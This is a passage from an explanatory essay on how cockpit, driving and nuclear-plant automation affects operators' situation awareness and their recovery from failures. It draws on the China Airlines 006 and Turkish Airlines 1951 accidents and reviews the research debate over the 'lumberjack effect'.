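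The flight recorder stored the position of the wheel, which turned as the autopilot made its corrections, along with the bank angle:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
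| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Between the first and third rows, the wheel deflection more than tripled while the bank changed by about a degree. The heading also changed little, moving only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the wheel was the only clear sign of trouble. According to the NTSB, the captain did not regularly check the wheel and did not have his hands on it.

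He was watching the airspeed. With three engines, an aircraft of that weight should have been cruising at about 37,000 feet, but the automation kept accurately tracking the wrong target, near 41,000 feet, and the aircraft lost about a quarter of a knot every second. The autopilot's correction also held a wing down without using the rudder, so the aircraft slipped sideways, which increased drag and reduced the speed further.

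The captain first switched off the performance management system and turned a small wheel to make the autopilot lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at about 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. The control wheel returned to the centre over the next few seconds. The aircraft rolled over, pitched to almost 70 degrees nose down and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, the captain no longer knew which way up he was. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after he could see the horizon, and landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured, and the dive tore away large parts of the horizontal tail.

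The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It thought he would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, as his training recommended after an engine failure.

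The recorder data confirm that the autopilot masked the early signs of trouble, but it did not mask the bank that followed. The aircraft was banking to the right from 10:13:58, and for the next 52 seconds the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed the bank. The captain missed it because his attention had narrowed to one instrument.

### Clumsy automation

Automation can also give people more work at the wrong moment. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called this "clumsy automation". Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, define it as automation that helps when people have little to do and adds work when they are busiest. A typical case is an autopilot that a crew must reprogram just before landing. It may reduce their workload over the whole flight but still hinder them during the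 most critical minutes.

Woods and Patterson explain the timing by what they call escalation. A fault usually disturbs other parts of the process, which produces more alarms and more data to interpret. People have to find the cause, protect the equipment and revise their plans, often all at once. They also need to bring in others and keep them informed. Any work that the automation requires adds to this load.

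The main example is a hydraulic leak in an auxiliary power unit during a space shuttle launch. The controllers responsible for the unit quickly calculated that the leak was too slow to require aborting the ascent. But they also had to tell the flight director, plan a different order for shutting down the power units that would let them learn more about the leak, and have the change passed on to the astronauts. Controllers of other systems and the engineers who had designed the unit then wanted information, and there was a series of meetings about the docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth. Technology helped in this case because the controllers worked on shared voice channels, where their colleagues could overhear most of what they needed without anyone stopping to brief them.

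Diagnostic expert systems, which were meant to identify faults and recommend a response, did much worse. They typically presented an explanation after finishing their analysis, when the people in charge were already testing their own ideas and dealing with the consequences of the fault. Comparing the program's answer with the other displays was extra work, so people ignored the program. The nuclear industry had had much the same experience in the early 1980s, when it tried to automate fault diagnosis by other methods and gave up.

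Sarter and Woods found smaller versions of the problem when they asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline about times when the flight management system had surprised them. In fifty-four reports, the system had rejected data that pilots entered. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry, and the "Invalid Entry" message did not help pilots find the right format. These rejections often happened when pilots were short of time, and sometimes contributed to their flying at the wrong altitude. In six reports, pilots could not disengage the mode that guides the aircraft down to the runway. One crew, told at a late stage to hold their altitude and turn left, tried two other modes without success and finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.

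Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and the survey asked specifically for problems, so these numbers don't measure how often such problems happen. The replies do illustrate the kind of work that clumsy automation creates. Bainbridge had argued that a person who takes over in abnormal conditions needs to be less loaded than average, but a crew searching for the right data format during a descent is more loaded.

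### The failures that automation prevents

The China Airlines aircraft had lost power on the same engine twice in the four days before the accident, both times at 41,000 feet or above. Each time the crew restarted the engine at a lower altitude and flew on to their destination, leaving only a few lines in the logbook. Investigators looked at those flights because a third one had gone wrong. On many other flights, the autopilot corrects for turbulence or uneven thrust as it did in the first few minutes of the emergency on flight 006. Those corrections leave no record, and in most cases they are good control even though they are hidden.

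Automation is also the only practical defence against some disturbances. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) notes that a power grid can become unstable within seconds or tens of seconds, while operators in an unfamiliar situation may need 15 to 30 minutes to assess it and act. In Ohio in 2003, operators had hours but still did not take the drastic step of cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid, because they did not fully understand what was happening. That blackout is therefore both an example of masking and an argument for more automation, specifically equipment that disconnects customers automatically. Bainbridge made a similar exception for failures that develop within a few seconds. She wrote that they need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the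 consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, then one of the most automated airliners. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener added that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised", and that it could either increase or decrease workload.

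Accident reports are good evidence that these failures happen and of how they unfold, but not of whether automation makes loss of control more or less common overall, because they leave out the cases in which automation prevented an accident. Incident reports have a similar limitation. Sarter and Woods point out that the reports researchers had analysed from the US aviation reporting system covered only events serious enough to threaten safety. Measuring the net effect would require comparing how often crews lose control with and without a given form of automation on similar flights.

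## Why does automating one level of control reduce awareness at the others?

If the captain of China Airlines flight 006 had been flying by hand, he would have felt the correction needed for the failed engine growing. That information comes from tracking, but it would have been most useful at the higher levels of control. It might have led him to give up the altitude sooner (regulating) or to rethink how the crew was handling the engine (monitoring).

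The argument that this kind of loss is general combines Bainbridge's account of operators with Hollnagel's levels of control:

1. By acting at a low level of control, people learn about the state of the process.
2. They use what they learn to adjust targets, plans and goals at higher levels.
3. Automation that assumes the low-level work removes the acting, and often the information that came with it.
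4. People's awareness at the higher levels therefore weakens, unless something else supplies the information.

For example, a driver heading to the airport on an icy road feels the car lose grip and slows to 80 kilometres an hour. The driver can no longer arrive by one o'clock, and so must skip the fuel stop and perhaps give up the flight. If the car steers itself and holds its own speed, the driver may have no reason to work out these consequences.

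### What people learn by acting

People learn about a situation by controlling it, partly through the feel of the controls and partly because they have to look at what they are doing. A driver who steers by hand needs to check the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds, according to research cited in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014). While checking the road, the driver also sees the brake lights ahead and the sign for the exit.

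Manual control gives operators limited information about a system. Bainbridge wrote that they notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of their control task, but may be just as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in other variables. For example, a driver can sense grip through the steering, but not how much fuel is left.

It is plausible that people use low-level information at higher levels of control, but researchers have mostly assumed this. Hollnagel and colleagues say a major advantage of their driving model is that it shows how disturbances spread between levels, but the model is descriptive, and they did not test it experimentally. Much of the information people need for planning never passes through the lower levels. For example, a driver learns of a changed flight time from a phone call, whether or not the car is steering itself. Automating tracking should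 therefore do the most harm when plans depend on the condition of the vehicle or process, such as its grip or thrust.

Automation always takes over actions a person would otherwise perform, but it can still leave them the information about what is happening. On flight 006, the wheel was turning in front of the captain, but nothing required him to look at it.

### Working storage

Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what operators keep in mind about the current state of a process. It consists of predictions and decisions they have made and expect to need, rather than raw readings. For example, a driver may not remember how fast the van behind is going, but has already decided to let it pass before pulling out. If the lorry ahead then brakes, the driver knows at once that the next lane is not free.

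Working storage takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She inferred that someone who has to take over quickly from automation can act only on minimal information. This inference is sensible, but it is based on a custom rather than an experiment. The arriving operators had also been away from the plant, while someone who has been watching the automation presumably still knows some of what the process is doing.

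An operator can be alert and still lack working storage. For example, one who has just arrived may not know why the last shift lowered the pressure.

### Active and passive processing

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform more slowly or less well when they must take over from automation. In the best-known experiment on its causes, Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave participants a navigation task with an expert system. Depending on the level of automation, the system left every decision to the participant, offered advice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or made every decision itself. Then the system failed and participants had to decide alone.

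Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. They still noticed the relevant facts but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. If they had simply stopped looking, they should have noticed less too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who is given a route can read the facts without working out what each one implies for the choice, as they would have to if they were choosing the route themselves.

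This is good evidence that automating a decision weakens people's understanding of that decision. It is only indirect evidence about how automating one level affects awareness at another, because the program took over planning, which belongs to the monitoring level, and people's understanding of that same planning declined.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the task more finely. Thirty people controlled a simulated process that kept changing. The experimenters varied whether the person, the computer or both handled each part of the task: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times.

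People gained most in normal operation when the computer carried out the chosen option, but they recovered less well when the automation failed because they had not been doing that work themselves. Carrying out an option is the part of the task closest to tracking and regulating, so this result fits the idea that people learn something useful from hands-on work.

The result for selecting options is harder to reconcile with the argument. When the computer chose, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, whereas Endsley and Kiris had found that automated decisions reduced awareness. The difference may come from the tasks. When a process keeps changing, choosing between options leaves less time to watch it, so automating the choice could raise awareness. In any case, automation does not lower awareness for every function it takes over.

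People can also regain awareness without regaining control. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, found in 2005 that pilots using satellite navigation and a moving map could lose track of where they were. In a 2006 follow-up, even perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going reversed the effect. The conversation added no instruments or work at the controls, which suggests that the pilots had been missing the thinking that navigation used to require.

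### Where freed attention goes

The opposing claim is that automating tracking should improve awareness at the higher levels, because pilots who no longer have to keep a needle centred can think about the weather and the next runway. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) tested this by asking pilots what they were thinking about.

Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an arrival into New York in a simulator. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. The automation steered the aircraft along the route throughout. For the descent, pilots could choose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight management computer worked out when to descend and how to meet the restrictions. At the lower level, pilots worked this out themselves and entered each altitude and speed for the automation to hold. Every two minutes an experimenter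 asked them to classify their current thought as about the task at hand, about the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or unrelated to the flight. Each pilot answered eight times:

| When the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | The flight more broadly | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level of automation in use | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher level of automation in use | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
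| Pilot missing a restriction | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Pilot meeting the restrictions | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Pilots operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Pilots not operating the automation | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The first two rows support the opposing claim. With more automation, pilots thought about the flight more broadly almost twice as often, and their minds wandered no more than before. In the statistical model, which also accounted for whether pilots were meeting the restrictions, the odds of a broader thought rather than one about the task at hand were about three times as high at the higher level of automation.

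Mind-wandering depended instead on how well the flight was going. Pilots rarely thought about anything else when they were missing a restriction or making entries in the automation. When the flight was going to plan and they had nothing to enter, a quarter of their thoughts were about something other than flying. Casner and Schooler suggest that more reliable automation might therefore increase mind-wandering.

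The comparison between levels of automation is weaker than the percentages make it look. The pilots chose the level themselves, so those using the lower one may have been in different circumstances, and they gave only 24 answers. Thoughts counted as being about the broader flight also included what to enter into the computer later, which is as much planning how to operate the automation as planning the flight. Casner and Schooler did not measure awareness, because they feared that questions about it would reveal the purpose of the study. The autopilot did the tracking at both levels, so they were studying the automation of regulating and some planning.

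Research on driving gives more direct evidence about awareness. De Winter and colleagues reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and the gap ahead while the driver steers, and of highly automated driving, in which the car also steers and the driver need not watch the road continuously. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload on average at 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. With high automation, they also completed over two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as when driving manually.

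Several studies found that drivers used this spare capacity to become more aware of their surroundings. Ma and Kaber (2005) paused a driving simulator at intervals to ask drivers about the situation. Those with adaptive cruise control scored 83 per cent and manual drivers scored 68 per cent, though each group had only nine people. Davis and colleagues (2008) asked twelve people in a real military vehicle to spot as many objects as they could while following a convoy. They spotted 47 per cent of the objects when the vehicle drove itself and 39 per cent when they drove.

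Other studies found instead that drivers paid less attention to the road with high automation. Barnard and Lai (2010) gave six people visual tasks to do while driving. They noticed 63 per cent of the sheep and police cars that suddenly appeared at the roadside with high automation, and 77 per cent when driving manually. When Carsten and colleagues (2012) let drivers entertain themselves, those with high automation used a DVD player about a third of the time. They looked at the road 53 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for manual drivers.

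De Winter and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at what drivers were attending to. Drivers who were instructed or motivated to look for things outside did better than manual drivers, and those busy with something else did worse. They add that a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road in order to steer. In a highly automated car the driver doesn't have to steer, so where they look depends on their motives and on what else is available.

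This explanation fits the results well, but almost all of the studies in the workload analysis took place in simulators, and they averaged one hour of driving. Such short sessions, with an experimenter present, may be better evidence of how people can use spare attention than of how they will use it after six months of commuting.

### Vigilance and complacency

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments, reported by Norman Mackworth in 1950, that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She therefore thought that an automatic alarm was needed to detect unlikely faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log, a traditional remedy, works poorly because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

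Complacency has a different cause, the automation's reliability. It can therefore affect someone who is fresh and alert, while someone suspicious of the automation can still tire. Complacency can be a fairly sensible use of attention. Suppose that one autothrottle fails on one approach in 100, and pilots check it often enough to miss only a tenth of the failures. Another fails on one approach in 10,000, so pilots seldom check it and miss nine tenths. In this illustration, pilots miss one failure in 1,000 approaches with the first and about one in 11,000 with the second. The second is safer overall, but when it fails, the crew is nine times as likely to miss the failure.

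Warning people that automation may fail doesn't necessarily keep them attentive. In a study by Omae and colleagues (2005), described by de Winter and colleagues, thirty people rode in a real automated car on a test track. They had been told that its steering might fail and that they would have to intervene, but eight of them fell asleep.

Having people check everything doesn't solve the problem either. Bainbridge described an experiment in which people had a computer to help them but still made the decisions themselves, then checked the computer as well. The extra work made overall performance worse than it was without the computer.

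In a later study by Casner and Schooler, summarised by UC Santa Barbara, radio calls and configuring systems helped to keep pilots from tiring but could also cause them to miss events. When nothing interrupted them, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time and often missed events as a result. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) also found that pilots who often let their minds wander during automated flight had more trouble with tasks that depend on awareness, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This correlation does not show that mind-wandering caused the trouble.

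### Mode awareness

People can be alert and understand the flight situation well but still be wrong about what the automation will do. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it pursues. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active and what it implies.

Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg as a possible mode awareness error, in which the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is less than 900 feet a minute, so the entry would have made the aircraft descend almost four times as fast as intended.

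Modes can also change without a deliberate command. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in an apparent landing gear fault. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, a light force on the control wheel accidentally disengaged the function holding the altitude. The crew did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed.

Accidents don't show how common such confusion is. *Automation surprise* (2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that automation surprised each of them about three times a year on average. Fewer than a tenth of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The researchers attributed the surprises to the complexity of the systems and their interfaces rather than to errors of thinking. However, the survey leaves out any confusion that pilots never noticed because it had no consequences.

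### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying as part of his training on airline routes. The captain was instructing him, and a third pilot was there to observe and point out anything they missed.

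The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the left of two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. It read minus 8 feet, but the system treated the reading as valid. The autothrottle used the left altimeter, while the autopilot in use used the right one, which was correct.

Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, the normal line of descent to the runway, so the crew had to descend and lose speed to reach it. They selected a steeper descent from 2,000 feet. Because of the false height, the autothrottle then switched to a mode that reduces thrust to idle for touchdown and normally operates only below 27 feet. "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' main displays, and the thrust levers moved back. The descent masked the fault because the crew would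 have expected idle thrust at that moment.

The aircraft reached the glide path at about 1,300 feet. From there it needed thrust to hold its speed, and the autothrottle supplied none. The autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose further and further, which maintained lift as the speed fell. At about 800 feet the crew selected a landing speed of 144 knots. The aircraft slowed through 144 knots at 750 feet and kept slowing, while the crew worked through the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the airspeed indicator began to flash. Nobody reacted until the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall, 24 seconds after the speed had fallen below 144 knots. By then the aircraft was at 460 feet and flying at 107 knots.

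The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over. The autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots pushed the levers fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

Of the possible explanations, a loss of mode awareness fits best. The crew had selected a speed, which is control at the regulating level, and apparently believed that the autothrottle was tracking it. The captain remarked on the altimeter fault about nine minutes before the crash, and the observing pilot mentioned it again as they neared the glide path. But they did not know what the fault meant for the thrust, and the Board found that neither their manuals nor their training covered this. Participants in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris similarly perceived information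 without understanding it.

Boredom and wandering thoughts explain much less, because the crew was busy. The Board judged that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. A pilot working the levers by hand would have had to add thrust on reaching the glide path, and would probably have noticed if the speed kept falling. But busy pilots can also forget to add thrust when flying by hand, so we cannot tell from this accident how much the automation contributed to the crew's loss of awareness.

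Boeing had examined two earlier cases in 2004, in which the same mode engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had adequate warnings and could intervene in time. That reasoning assumes crews will be watching the speed when they need to intervene.

Sidney Dekker, who investigated the crew's actions for the Board, classed the accident as an automation surprise in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009). He linked it to "buggy mental models", or mistaken beliefs about how the automation worked, and to how pilots learned about it. In a passage quoted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, he objected to advice from the manufacturer that in effect told crews to mistrust their machine and "stare harder" at it. His objection is persuasive for the word "RETARD" on the display, since a pilot who stared at it would still have needed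 to know why it was there. But pilots needed no special knowledge to interpret the falling airspeed.

### Measuring awareness during supervision

Recent studies measure awareness in people who supervise automation, but they have not tested whether automating one level weakens awareness at another. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked eighteen people to watch for other vehicles converging on a simulated self-driving car or drone. The participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were, or both. Their awareness was lower with the drone, where hazards could also come from above and below. It was higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and the vest did not increase their workload.

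Participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire whose overall score is usually

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much the person has to give. A harder scene therefore lowers the score even if the person understands it equally well. The drone's lower score came partly from higher demand, but ratings of understanding also fell. Wang and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that the questionnaire reflects confidence more than accurate knowledge. People wearing the vest may have felt more aware than they were.

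*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) used an objective test of situation awareness. Thirty-one people did simplified cockpit tasks in which they monitored an autopilot, took over when it failed, managed fuel, watched for system faults and answered radio calls. About every two minutes, the experimenters blanked the screen and asked eighteen yes-or-no questions, six for each component of situation awareness. For example, a participant might have to say whether a pump was on (perception), whether the level in a tank was rising (understanding) and whether it would fall below its limit in the next thirty seconds (anticipation).

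The aim was to predict these scores from brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat and other signals, so that a machine could one day detect when its supervisor was losing track of the situation. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, the models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for understanding and 0.26 for anticipation. The signals therefore carried some information about awareness, but the models could not use them to predict understanding, the component that fell in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

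Researchers could adapt this method to test the effect of one level on another by having the same people steer by hand in some trials and let automation steer in others. In Smith and colleagues' version, people learn nothing about the fuel from steering, so the comparison would show only whether automatic steering frees attention. To test whether people also lose information, researchers would need to add something that people can feel through the controls and that should change their plans, such as a strengthening headwind or ice on the road.

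## Does more automation make recovery from its failures worse?

If automation weakens people's awareness of the process they supervise, they should recover less well when the automation fails, and worse still if it had been doing more of the work. The psychologist Christopher Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder. While the automation works, however, a higher degree of it should improve the joint performance of person and machine and reduce the person's workload.

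In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but harm their performance more when it fails.

Even if the effect is real, less automation is not always the better choice. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves G seconds whenever it works and costs an extra L seconds whenever it fails, which happens with probability p. It saves time on average if

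(1 − p)G > pL

With G = 10 and L = 60, that holds if the automation fails less than once in seven uses. If a failure would destroy an aircraft, L is much larger, and the automation may have to fail far less often.

### Pooling eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the claim in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They searched databases and journals from 1990 onwards, asked other researchers for unpublished reports, and kept the 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation.

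Few of these experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, and then by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. In the version that allows for ties, this is

τ = (C − D) / √(P₁P₂)

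Here C is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. P₁ is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and P₂ is the number not tied on the result. Suppose people do significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, whose results do not differ. Then C = 2, D = 0, P₁ = 3 and P₂ = 2, so τ is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

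Finally, they averaged tau across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Rose with more automation | No clear change | Fell | Mean tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

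The evidence that automation helps while it works is strong, but the evidence about failures is weaker. The p values come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. These tests are legitimate for a prediction made in advance, but the more usual two-tailed test would double the p values, to about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so the second and fourth rows may partly measure the same thing.

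Tau also measures how consistent a result is, but not how large. In an experiment with two conditions, a half-second delay and a one-minute delay both give a tau of −1 if they are statistically significant. A real effect counts as zero if the experiment is too small to detect it.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for where the harm begins. Six experiments had compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out actions. The mean tau across these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern.

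This advice is sensible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding about active processing. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both. The boundary is a good hypothesis that other groups still need to test.

### A test with nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the effect extends to complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested it by reanalysing data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden laboratory in Norway, in which licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant.

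Eight crews of three used a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures. Each crew worked in one manual condition and three with increasing degrees of automation. A session began with a routine test of about half an hour, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves that operate the plant's pressure relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, which the crew could deal with by closing a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then triggered the relief system again, and an automatic reactor shutdown triggered it a third time. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

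The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response time or how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation. This result was statistically stronger than the one for awareness, according to the figures in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018).

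The same talk covered three other simulator studies. In a French one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, on awareness or on workload. Judging by the statistics, there were only six participants, most of them engineers working alone. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. Experts identified 17 events in which the crew was probably out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

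The remaining study, from 1998, raises a problem with the concept of degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate it for six realistic scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, but they could justify almost any classification of the scenarios by changing the formula. If researchers cannot say which of two real working situations is more automated, the lumberjack effect is hard to apply to either. Comparing two versions of one system is easier for a designer, because one version often does everything the other does and more.

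### Students, experts and small samples

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning object that the pooled experiments provide little evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it counted as showing no effect.

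Mica Endsley replied in a 2024 commentary that the trends in these studies generally support the lumberjack effect. The twenty controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The ranking method recorded this result as a zero, which makes the absence of an effect look more certain than it is. Two of the other studies were very small, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other, so these results are weak evidence for either side.

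Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off did not depend on whether participants were experts, but they had only three studies of experts. Research at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gives some reason not to dismiss findings from novices. It developed methods for studying novices on common control room tasks, and a later test of formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator supported the earlier findings. But that work did not test the lumberjack effect. Experts might recover better because they know the process, or worse because they have learned to depend on automation that rarely fails.

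The nuclear experiment also has a small sample. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences measured for each crew. A delay that mattered in an emergency could easily be smaller. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance), with a statistical power of 0.94. This makes a large effect less likely, but power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so the figure does not rule out smaller effects.

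### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' judgements. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had not understood when they needed to.

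Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire as a way to avoid interrupting a simulated emergency. They had developed it from an eye-tracking measure. In two earlier studies, scores on that measure correlated with an established awareness test, with a magnitude of about 0.5. These correlations support the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. The degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis treated 22 operators as independent, although members of a crew share information. The reported rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence against the lumberjack effect. The lack of any effect on the crews' performance is more relevant.

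Another difficulty is that each crew met a stuck valve in all four conditions, so Endsley doubted that it surprised anyone after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that some crews never found the solution. Randomising the order stops practice from favouring one condition, but it does not make the fourth stuck valve as unexpected as the first. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, noted that people often miss the first failure of an automated system and then get better at detecting later ones. Most laboratory experiments also expose participants to repeated failures, so this limitation applies to much of the evidence on both sides.

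Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own reports of difficulty deserved more weight, and Loft agreed. Jamieson and Skraaning countered that operators might simply dislike unfamiliar automation. The reports may also show that experts had to work harder for the same result, which would matter on a busier day.

Finally, Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so their experiment could test only the part of the claim about failures, not the trade-off between routine work and failures. Wickens and colleagues concluded that it remains open whether the effect applies to complex work, and rejected the statement that the model "has little to offer designers". Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

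Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means. Endsley reads it as a statement about probability, which a few contrary studies cannot refute. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a general prediction that more automation worsens recovery. Endsley's reading is easier to reconcile with the mixed results, but it is of limited use to designers until researchers can predict when the effect will occur. Endsley named some conditions that make the effect more likely, including continuous control and competing demands on attention. She argued that the nuclear crews, who were working through a checklist, had faced neither. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had been dealing with several problems at once.

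### What counts as an automation failure?

Wickens and colleagues' first objection was that a valve failed in the nuclear experiment, but the automation never did. They thought a working procedure system would plausibly help operators manage a broken valve, and that a more automated one might help more. In their view, a proper test would have made the procedure system stop working or recommend a wrong step.

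Endsley sided with Jamieson and Skraaning here, because many real automation failures begin with a fault outside the automation. On China Airlines flight 006 an engine lost power while the autopilot worked as designed, and on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 an altimeter gave a false height. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions about human performance. A definition limited to breakdowns inside the automation would leave out both accidents, while one that covered every unexpected behaviour would group very different problems together.

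Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out their alternative, which has three categories of failure caused by automation:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation itself stops working or gives bad output | A procedure system loses power |
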